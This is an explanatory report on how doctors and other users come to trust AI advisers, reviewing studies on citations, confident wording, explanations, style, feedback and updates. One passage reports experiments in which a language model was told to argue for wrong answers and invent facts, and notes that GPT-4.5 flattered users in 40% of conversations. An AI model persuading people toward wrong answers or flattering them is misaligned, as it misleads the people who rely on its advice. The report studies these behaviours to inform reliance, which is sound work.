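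Detecting small differences in error rates can require large samples. In the earlier example, checking an answer was worthwhile only if the system was wrong in more than 2.5% of cases. Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 cases and finds 20 errors, or 2%. The 95% interval runs from 1.3% to 3.1%, so even this test doesn't settle whether checking is worthwhile.

Serious errors are even harder to measure, because a good system makes few of them. If a hospital finds none in 300 cases, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no serious errors in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, finding no errors in n cases is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n. A hospital that assesses 20,000 patients a year could find no serious errors in a test of 300 cases and still have about 200 a year. To bring the upper limit down to one in 1,000, it would need about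 3,000 cases without a serious error.

These calculations account only for chance error. They assume that the test cases resemble future ones, and a larger sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong patients.

Comparing several systems also tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. Suppose a hospital tests five systems on 100 cases each, and all five have a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors are independent, the highest score will average about 93%, purely by luck. A hospital that buys the winner and expects 93% accuracy will be expecting too much. It can get a fairer estimate by testing the winner again on new cases.

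The hospital also has to repeat the test when the developer updates the system, so the contract must require the developer to announce updates. The hospital should run both versions on the same cases and look at those where their answers differ. Suppose the two disagree on 20 of 300 yes-or-no cases, and the new version is right in 14 of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of improvement. Performance can also change without an update, as patients, equipment and habits change. Dutta and colleagues therefore calculated the model's performance week by week, and found no decline over a test of less than six months.

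A small hospital may never see enough cases to do all this alone. Pooling results with other hospitals that use the same version gives a more precise average. But the first sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across sites, so even a precise average could be badly wrong for one hospital. The pooled result is a reasonable starting point, and a few hundred local cases can show whether the hospital's own result is far from it.

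## Reading a recommendation: citations, confidence, explanations and polish

Once a hospital has chosen an AI adviser, its doctors still have to decide whether to follow each recommendation. A signal can help them only if it tends to differ between the system's right answers and its wrong ones, which rules out the developer's name. Citations, confident wording and explanations change from one answer to the next, so they could in principle help.

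### Citations and links

A citation lets the reader compare the answer with its source. A system that finds a good source may also be more likely to be right. But a citation can raise trust even when no one reads it.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this with 303 people, who each asked a website ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the website added zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links to web pages related to the answer, while others got links picked at random from those for earlier participants' questions.

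Average trust in ChatGPT's answers was 7.73 out of 10 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but they estimate the increase at only about 0.13 points, compared with 0.39 for related citations, so people responded to quality to some extent. Even the related pages were not ChatGPT's sources, because the website found them by searching for the finished answer.

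Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over its number, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people check what they already distrust. Looking at the links could also have reduced trust, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations because participants chose which links to check. People who discovered a random citation did not trust the website's later answers any less.

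Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment in which 4,927 American adults rated Google's AI-written answers to nine search queries on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines. Links raised trust by only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. The increase was about the same whether all the links were valid or one was invalid.

This result is weaker evidence of blind trust than it may seem, because each faulty answer had only one bad link. That link led nowhere or to an irrelevant page, so a participant who clicked a different one would have found nothing wrong. Ding and colleagues replaced every citation, which may be why they found a difference and Li and Aral did not. Still, Li and Aral found no sign that participants noticed the bad links, even though those who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each query.

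Li and Aral had to leave two of Google's original answers out of this comparison because they were already faulty. One, about how governments fight inflation, included policies for fighting deflation and cited an article about deflation. The link led to a real article, so a reader who checked only that would have missed the error.

Both experiments measured ratings, which can differ from behaviour. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured reliance instead. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with right and wrong answers from an invented AI system. When the answers came with sources that participants could open, people relied more on the right answers and less on the wrong ones. Sources can therefore help people tell good advice from bad, at least when the sources are real and contain relevant information.

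### How dermatology physicians used citations

The most detailed evidence about professionals comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built a system called CORA, which searches guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages and gives them to a language model. The model chooses an answer and lists the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

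For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its passages, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and gave a final answer. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge the text and not the reputation of its source.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain came from the citations, because it had no group that saw CORA's answers without them and no group that simply got a second chance to think.

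The citations were informative on average. Three physicians each rated the passages for 192 of the questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where at least two of the three found a supporting passage, and on 65.8% of the others.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supporting passage | 143 | 11 |
| No supporting passage | 25 | 13 |

Physicians found support for 85% of CORA's right answers, but also for 46% of its wrong ones. A supporting passage therefore gives a doctor a modest reason for more confidence, since support was nearly twice as common when CORA was right. Finding no support is a stronger reason for doubt, because this was 3.6 times as common when CORA was wrong.

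Chanda and colleagues then calculated RAIR and RSR, the rates at which people accept useful corrections and resist harmful ones, this time using each physician's own rating of the passages.

| Physician's own rating | Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supporting passage | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
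| No supporting passage | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

When physicians thought a passage supported CORA's answer, they accepted far more of its useful corrections. But they also gave up their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where CORA was wrong, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support.

The fall from 92.0% to 34.8% comes from just 48 decisions. The 95% intervals run from 79% to 100% and from 17% to 53%, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The physicians also judged support themselves, after seeing CORA's answer, so it wasn't randomly assigned. A physician who was already unsure might have found a passage more convincing and also been more willing to switch, even if the passage had little influence. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary citation quality and answer correctness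 separately.

Chanda and colleagues also count 23 right answers that physicians changed to wrong ones. The table shows 17 because it includes only cases where CORA was wrong. CORA must have been right in the other six, so the physicians abandoned an answer that CORA had also given. The paper gives no explanation for these six changes. The changes may have been slips or second thoughts, but wrong advice from CORA can't have caused them.

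The physicians lost more by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice, although the paper's title emphasises false reliance. They rejected 61 useful corrections and dropped 17 right answers because of wrong advice. Even when they saw no supporting passage, CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements in the table (67%). The same figures imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so physicians who always followed it would have scored higher than the 82.6% they achieved. They had no way to know this, because nobody told them which of CORA's answers were right.

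A cited passage can seem to support a wrong answer because it covers the right subject. Chanda and colleagues point out that a source may discuss the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. For example, an AI might recommend waiting six months before a biopsy of a lump and cite a genuine guideline on that kind of lump. If the guideline doesn't say when waiting is safe, the AI could just as easily have cited it for the opposite advice. A doctor can test a citation by asking whether it would fit the next most likely answer just as well.

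Physicians in ordinary practice may benefit less from citations than the physicians in this experiment, who had to rate every passage and for whom CORA highlighted the relevant sentences. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, where checking was optional, people looked at the links for only a tenth of the answers.

### Confident wording and longer answers

Confident wording would be a good signal if a system sounded sure when it was likely to be right and hesitant when it wasn't. Many language models have some of the information needed to do this. When a model chooses between possible answers, it gives each one a probability. Earlier research found that these probabilities match the model's accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice questions, but users normally see only the model's words.

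Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about a model's confidence is lost when people read its answers. In their experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own probabilities and with the correct answers. They looked for a *calibration gap*, the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's, and a *discrimination gap*, the difference in how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

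An invented example shows why both matter. Suppose an AI gives a doctor 100 answers. It assigns 95% confidence to 60 of them, of which 57 are right, and 55% confidence to the other 40, of which 22 are right, so 79 are right in total. If all 100 answers are worded with equal confidence, the doctor might give each one a 90% chance of being right, which is 11 points too high on average. If the doctor later learns the true average and lowers the figure to 79%, that corrects the overall level of trust, but the doctor still can't tell which 40 answers need checking.

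When people read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how accurate the answers were. The size of this error may not apply elsewhere, because the researchers deliberately chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right. Most participants also knew too little about the subjects to judge the answers, so they had to rely on the wording more than a doctor would in their own field.

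Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Training is one likely reason models write at such length. Kim and colleagues, who ran the experiment with Theta, note that people tend to favour longer and more detailed explanations, and that developers often train models on people's preferences. A long answer may therefore result from this training rather than from strong evidence.

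When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording to match the models' own probabilities, both gaps shrank. People can evidently use expressions of confidence when they are informative.

People also respond to expressions of doubt that carry no information about accuracy. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from an invented AI search engine that was right half the time. For some participants, the AI expressed doubt in half of its answers, chosen without regard to whether they were right. When the doubt was in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but it seems...", people were less confident in the AI's answers, agreed with them less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version, "There is uncertainty, but it seems...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

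Random doubt improved accuracy, and a further analysis of the data suggests that people followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Participants could look things up, so the doubt may have prompted some of them to check, and people who check are more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one.

The benefit also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose doubt makes people 10 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong answer and 4 points less likely to follow a right one. If p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, the change in accuracy on yes-or-no questions, in percentage points, is

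10 × (1 − p) − 4 × p

When an AI expresses doubt at random, its users' accuracy rises by 3 points if the AI is right half the time, but falls by 2.6 points if it is right 90% of the time, because the doubt makes people reject more right answers than wrong ones. The gains and losses cancel out when the AI is right about 71% of the time. A good medical AI should therefore not express doubt at random, although expressing it in cases where the AI is likely to be wrong could still help a lot.

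Some systems instead use colours to show confidence in individual statements. Li and Aral tested this too, and they conclude that highlighting reduces trust "whether that confidence is high or low". But every highlighted answer in their experiment had orange highlights for low confidence, either alone or with green ones for high confidence, so the experiment can't show what a mark of high confidence does by itself.

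Orange highlighting appears to have caused most of the drop in trust. Across both versions, highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on the seven-point scale, and trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange than for answers with both colours. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, they trusted answers with both colours about as much as answers with no highlighting.

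The researchers added the colours by hand, marking claims orange if they had found conflicting evidence online and green if the claims had valid references. The colours therefore didn't represent the model's own confidence either. Readers may well be right to trust an answer less when its claims are disputed.

### Explanations

An explanation helps a doctor catch a mistake in the AI's advice only if it includes something the doctor can check, such as the irregular edge of a lump. An explanation without such a detail may still sound convincing.

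Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. These explanations give reasons why the answer might be right, but don't necessarily describe how the model arrived at it. In the experiment with Theta, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from the AI, so they didn't help people tell which answers were right.

Explanations that contradicted themselves were an important exception. People relied less on wrong answers with these explanations than on wrong answers with no explanation. Contradictions are unusually easy to notice because the reader doesn't need to know anything about the subject. A layperson gets no comparable warning from a fluent, consistent explanation of a wrong answer.

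Experts might do better, since they can compare an explanation with what they know. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

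Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more accurate than those who got only a diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who got a list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the AI's errors.

But the groups didn't get equally good advice, so some of the advantage may have come from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step, in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis, and in 65% when it gave a list, counting only the first item. In cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 90% with a bare diagnosis, and the researchers found no significant effect of the reasoning. That comparison leaves out many of the cases in which advice could make a difference. A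 separate analysis that kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

The share of radiologists whose final diagnosis matched GPT-4's gives a clearer idea of what each format did.

| Format | Diagnosis and explanation both right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis and explanation both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
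| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

In the last column, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare diagnosis, which doesn't support the claim that reasoning exposes errors. Reasoning seems to protect against the AI's errors only when compared with the list. The middle column shows that errors in the reasoning didn't deter radiologists from accepting a right diagnosis. This was good for their accuracy, but it also suggests that they gave little weight to the reasoning itself.

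These percentages are limited evidence because the step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in only four of the 20 cases, and the three formats were not always wrong in the same cases. The radiologists also gave no answer before they saw the advice, so an answer that matches the advice doesn't prove that they relied on it.

The figure for lists may be high for a psychological reason. Spitzer and colleagues cite older research suggesting that the longer a list of possibilities is, the more complete it seems. A radiologist who sees five diagnoses may choose among them and not consider a sixth. Doctors often use such lists to keep an open mind, but a list from an AI might narrow their thinking instead.

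Some designers show users a picture of what is happening inside the model. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people who designed a chatbot with such a picture reported trusting the chatbot more than people who designed one without a picture. The paper suggests that the picture may simply have been reassuring. The higher trust didn't seem to come from people's greater confidence that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour. The effect on trust is also uncertain, because the groups did not differ in how much their trust changed from before to after using the chatbot.

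### Professional style, warmth and visual polish

Developers usually choose an AI adviser's tone and appearance for the whole system. A chatbot that always sounds warm or professional sounds that way even when it is wrong, so these features can't help a doctor decide which answers to follow. They may still affect how much the doctor follows its answers overall.

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, tested how style affects people's ratings of financial advice. They wrote the same recommendation in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and a member of an online forum, keeping the facts, numbers and main reasoning the same. They also varied the label, so that some of the advice named the wrong source and some named none. The 285 participants, all American adults, rated advice on decisions such as paying off credit card debt.

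People rated the planner's style as clearer and better suited to the situation than the AI style, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also thought advice in the planner's style was less likely to be harmful or misleading and came from a more knowledgeable source. The forum style also scored higher than the AI style for clarity and fit, but people thought its source knew less. Labels mattered less than style. An "expert" label made the source seem more knowledgeable and the advice somewhat clearer, while the "AI" label made no significant difference.

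This experiment nearly isolates style. However, independent readers thought the versions differed in potentially important information in five of the eight scenarios, mostly because the forum style included personal anecdotes. Participants also rated the advice without acting on it. Even so, the researchers wrote the planner's version without a planner, and language models can imitate that style just as easily. A professional tone is therefore poor evidence that a professional has reviewed the advice.

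Evidence on warmth is mixed. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual multiple-choice questions using either a warm or a neutral chatbot. The chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could look up anything they liked, and browser software recorded the pages they visited.

People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. Whether they checked the answers depended mainly on the person. Some checked regardless of the context, while others trusted the chatbot by default, so warmth didn't seem to work by discouraging checking. Those who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not.

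*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no such difference in behaviour. After talking with an AI, 38% to 44% of participants changed their decision from approval to rejection, however warm or personalised the AI was. Trust in the AI's competence predicted whether people relied on it, but other kinds of trust did not. The earlier research that Yazan and colleagues review is also divided. In one experiment, warmth didn't make people more willing to accept a chatbot. In another, people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

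Signs of other users' approval can also affect trust. Li and Aral added a line to some answers saying what share of users had found such information helpful. They drew the number at random, from 65% to 95% for some answers and from 5% to 35% for others, and participants had no way of knowing this. Trust was 0.21 points lower with the low numbers, although the answers were the same.

There is much less evidence on visual polish. Experiments that change only the look of an AI adviser are hard to find. The belief that polish misleads people draws heavily on older research about websites, such as the survey that Liao and Sundar cite. People may judge an AI adviser the same way, but unlike a visitor to an unfamiliar website, a doctor who uses one every day also sees many of its answers.

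In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of making charts used ChatGPT to produce some, and the results had an average of 2.4 design flaws. The participants still reported high trust and satisfaction, and eight of them linked their trust to how clear the charts seemed. They rarely checked the output, even though some said ChatGPT could misrepresent data. But nobody saw a plainer version of the same charts, so the study can't show how much of the trust came from the charts' appearance.

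To measure the effect of polish, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a polished or a plain interface that shows the same right and wrong answers. If polish raised reliance on right and wrong answers equally, it would help users of a very accurate system and harm users of a poor one. Ratings alone wouldn't be enough, because people may admire an interface without relying on it.

*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) compared a chatbot with a data dashboard. Participants often preferred the chatbot because it was efficient, but their preferences shifted towards the dashboard when they were asked to choose based on confidence in the result. The chatbot's answers were easy to get but harder to inspect, and some participants repeated a question to see whether the answer would change.

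## Learning from a system's record

A doctor who uses an AI adviser every day sees hundreds of its answers, and that experience could correct a false first impression created by its brand or confident tone. This depends largely on whether the doctor finds out which answers were right.

### Assistants that were always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. To give it a record, they had it argue for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth,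 it always argued against the participant's first answer.

In some groups, participants got feedback, meaning they saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many people adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment and fifth question | Feedback | AI always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students, a question they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
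| 2: students, a question they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: students, the right answer they were surest of | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3: students, the right answer they were surest of | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 4: online adults, an answer they were sure of | Yes | 90% | 55% | |

Experiment 3 gives the clearest comparison because the researchers assigned feedback at random. With feedback, people followed the assistant with the perfect record 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed them 38% and 48% of the time, a difference that is not statistically significant. This shows that people without feedback hadn't learned from the record, not that a bad record makes an assistant more persuasive.

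The 67% is not a success for the participants, though, because in experiment 3 the assistant was always wrong on the fifth question. Participants had started out 95% sure, on average, of the right answer. Those who had seen the assistant get four questions right had good reason to trust it more, and this made them more likely to accept its first mistake. Only 33% of them kept their right answer (a measure called relative self-reliance, or RSR), compared with 79% of those who knew that the assistant had always been wrong. Four right answers are also weak evidence of reliability, since an adviser that guesses on two-choice questions gets four in a row right one time in 16.

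Trust was high from the start. In experiment 4, 83% of the people who disagreed with the AI on the first question switched to its answer, before it had any record. After it had given four right answers, 90% of those who disagreed switched, which was not a statistically significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in these systems "is lost rather than gained".

People also noticed problems with the assistant's advice without always acting on them. In experiment 1, those whose assistant was never right rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still adopted its last answer. That figure is less surprising given that they were so unsure of their own answers that the researchers expected about 40% to switch by chance. In experiment 3, people who got no feedback resisted false claims more often than true ones on the first four questions. It is harder to explain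 why those who had heard only false claims were no more sceptical on the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

Experiment 4 also compared the AI with human advisers. People ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time, including conversations in which the adviser argued for the answer the person had already given. When the person and the adviser disagreed on the first question, the gap was wider, at 83% to 50%. On the last question, the AI's success rate was 55% if it had been right half the time and 90% if it had a perfect record. The record made no significant difference for human advisers (45% and 51%). These advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, and about half the time they had to argue against their own first answer.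 The experiment therefore doesn't show that a doctor would follow an AI over a specialist colleague.

The exact percentages may not apply to professionals. Three of the experiments used students, nobody earned money for right answers, and each person had only five short conversations. The researchers also chose hard questions, and an earlier group of students got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. The AI was allowed to invent facts, whereas an ordinary adviser errs by accident, and a hospital would probably notice an adviser that was always wrong. But the main result, that people learned from the record only with feedback, appeared both across the first two experiments and within the third. Knowledge of the subject may not replace feedback, since participants who rated themselves as more expert were no harder to persuade, although few claimed advanced knowledge.

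### Why many professions get poor feedback

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback like theirs is rare outside the laboratory. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear, and other causes can affect them. If a patient gets worse after a treatment that an AI recommended, the recommendation may have been wrong, or the disease may have been too advanced for any treatment to work.

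Some professionals see outcomes only for the option they chose. Suppose a loan officer follows an AI adviser that approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and rejects 300. Of the 700 who get loans, 665 repay, so the adviser seems to be right 95% of the time. But if 180 of the rejected applicants would also have repaid, it was right about only 785 of the 1,000, or 78.5%. The officer never learns about the 180, however long the bank uses the system. To estimate that number, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people the AI rejects and accept some losses.

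An adviser can also influence the answers that people later use to judge it. Suppose an AI classifies 900 lumps as harmless, but 10 are cancers. If doctors follow its advice, they will order no biopsies and record all 900 as harmless. An audit that compares the AI's answers with those records will find no mistakes among the 900. Doctors will find the 10 cancers later, perhaps at another hospital, where nobody connects them with the AI.

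This problem is older than AI. A 2018 article by Omron and colleagues, cited in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), described a "calibration gap" in the feedback doctors get on their diagnoses. According to its title, clinical experience alone is not enough to prevent serious diagnostic errors. People's own sense of how they are doing is a poor substitute for feedback. In research described in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done.

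With good feedback, learning whom to trust can be fairly simple. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte (2025) simulated communities whose members give more weight to anyone who outperforms them. The members learned whom to defer to without credentials or labels, and they learned faster when they shared what they knew about one another's performance. This partly answers Goldman's question of how novices can identify experts. But the members could see how well others performed, while the loan officer can't see how rejected applicants would have performed.

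### After a visible mistake

People may react too strongly when they see an AI make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people chose between forecasts from a statistical model and from a human. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) recounts that people were especially reluctant to use the model after seeing it perform, even if they had seen it do better than the human. In 2018 the same researchers reported that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly.

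Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019, which they called "algorithm appreciation". People gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two results are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. Both fit the pattern Jones and colleagues found, in which trust starts high and falls with evidence of error.

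How readily people take advice from an AI also depends on the task. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave people identical advice labelled as coming from an AI or from humans. People changed their answers more often for the AI when dating paintings, recognising cities or guessing incomes from census data, but more often for the humans when spotting sarcasm. This matched most participants' beliefs about who does each task better. Once people had decided to use the advice, the label made little difference to how much they changed their answers. Participants got no feedback, so the study measured their first impressions.

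An AI's confident mistakes can do lasting damage to users' trust. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet up to 10 cents on whether each of 60 answers from a simulated AI was right. The AI stated its confidence in each answer. For one group, that confidence was a useful guide throughout. For another, it was a useful guide for the first 10 answers, but the next five were wrong despite high stated confidence. It was then a useful guide again for the last 45.

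The second group bet about 5 cents on average after the mistakes, compared with 7 cents in the first group. They judged correctly whether the AI was right 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the first group. Their bets were no higher after the fortieth question than just before it. A single confident mistake had a small effect that was not statistically significant. Correct answers given with low stated confidence also reduced trust, but by less than confident mistakes.

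Caution after five such mistakes may be rational, because the participants couldn't know there would be no more. But it lowered their earnings to about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2. Their judgement recovered sooner than their willingness to bet. In the later questions, they were right about the AI 90% of the time but still bet cautiously.

Newer work with generative AI suggests that people can also respond too weakly to a record. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed each of 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. If they had expected the same success rate and cared only about average winnings, they would have bid about 45, 35 and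 25 cents. Their bids averaged 27, 24 and 21 cents.

Bids fell by 6 cents, although the record alone would justify a fall of 20 cents, and people who had seen the best record undervalued the tool most. But they may have had other reasons to bid low. They had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill, and some people dislike any risk of losing money.

An AI may also get little credit when it is right. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser. When the adviser overlooked an invalid course choice, participants trusted the adviser less, even though every final schedule was correct. But they didn't trust the AI more when it visibly caught the mistake. Each participant had only one session, so the experiment doesn't show what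 would happen if the AI kept catching mistakes.

### Success at one task and failure at another

If a system has answered one kind of question well, people have reason to trust it with similar questions, but they can be wrong about which questions are similar. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected almost 19,000 examples of how people make this judgement. Each person estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

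For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people saw no connection and didn't revise their expectations of the system. When they did revise them, they were sometimes wrong. For example, people who saw the model Llama 2 correctly work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it got that problem wrong.

So a better model can give worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user recognises the first model's limits and asks it 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. The same user concludes that the second model is good at mathematics and asks it 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. It gets 200 of the 300 right, or 67%, although it is at least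 as good as the first model on every question.

They then compared eight real models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best if a user needed to be only 50% sure of a right answer before relying on a model, but worst if the user needed to be 99% sure. At 99%, the models' scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used a program to predict people's expectations and didn't observe anyone relying on the models. All eight models are now out of date.

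The best-known experiment on uneven abilities also used GPT-4. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2023, studied 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On creative tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. The researchers designed another task, which required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, so that GPT-4 would do badly. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got this task right, compared with 60% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

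A current model might do that task easily, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The experiment still shows that trained professionals can fail to notice when they have reached a system's limits. It doesn't prove that success at one type of task misled consultants about the other, because each consultant did only one type.

Dreyfuss and Raux suggest in *Human Learning about AI* (2024, revised 2025) that people make such misjudgements because they assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. In their tests, ChatGPT was about as likely to fail easy mathematics problems as hard ones, but people expected it to do worse on the hard ones. People also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when they saw it fail an easy problem than when they saw it fail a hard one.

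A longer record only partly corrected this. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and after each one they saw only how their pick had done. The AI got 66% of both easy and hard problems right, while humans got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of people ended up choosing it for both kinds, compared with 15% when it appeared as an anonymous "black box". A human-like appearance can therefore mislead people by affecting what they learn from a record as well as their first impression.

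The same assumption can make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Some were misunderstandings a person might have, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. Others were odd, such as a recommendation of baby food. Parents had rated both kinds equally useless, but 49% of those who saw the understandable mistakes chose to get a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the odd ones.

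Anthis and colleagues expected a similar result with their diagrams but didn't find it. People bid 23 cents after seeing the tool fail at easy diagrams and 25 cents after seeing it fail at hard ones, not a significant difference. The two experiments may not conflict, though, because failures at easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI more than failures at hard ones, and people can think less of a system without becoming less willing to pay for it.

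Seeing AI as similar to people also affects predictions about its choices. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to other people's choices than to GPT-4o's actual choices. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. A doctor may therefore trust an AI adviser's reading of bone scans too much because it has a good record on chest scans.

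### Records that an update makes out of date

A person can learn an adviser's strengths correctly and then lose the benefit when the developer replaces the model. Jones and colleagues had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 for their fourth experiment because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 after the third. On comparable questions, GPT-4.5 had flattered people in 40% of conversations, while GPT-5 did so in 8%.

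The change also removed a useful clue about when the AI was wrong. Across the experiments, the AI gave up the answer it was defending in 119 conversations, and in all but one of them that answer was wrong. A user of GPT-4.5 could have learned that when it backed down, its original answer was almost certainly wrong. GPT-5 never backed down in 702 conversations.

An update can make decisions worse even if it makes the AI more accurate. Suppose a doctor has learned that the AI is weak on small lumps, and so relies on it only for larger ones. The doctor judges small lumps alone, with 75% accuracy.

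| | Small lumps (200) | Larger lumps (800) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI alone | 100 | 760 | 860 |
| Doctor with old AI | 150 | 760 | 910 |
| New AI alone | 180 | 728 | 908 |
| Doctor with new AI and old habits | 150 | 728 | 878 |

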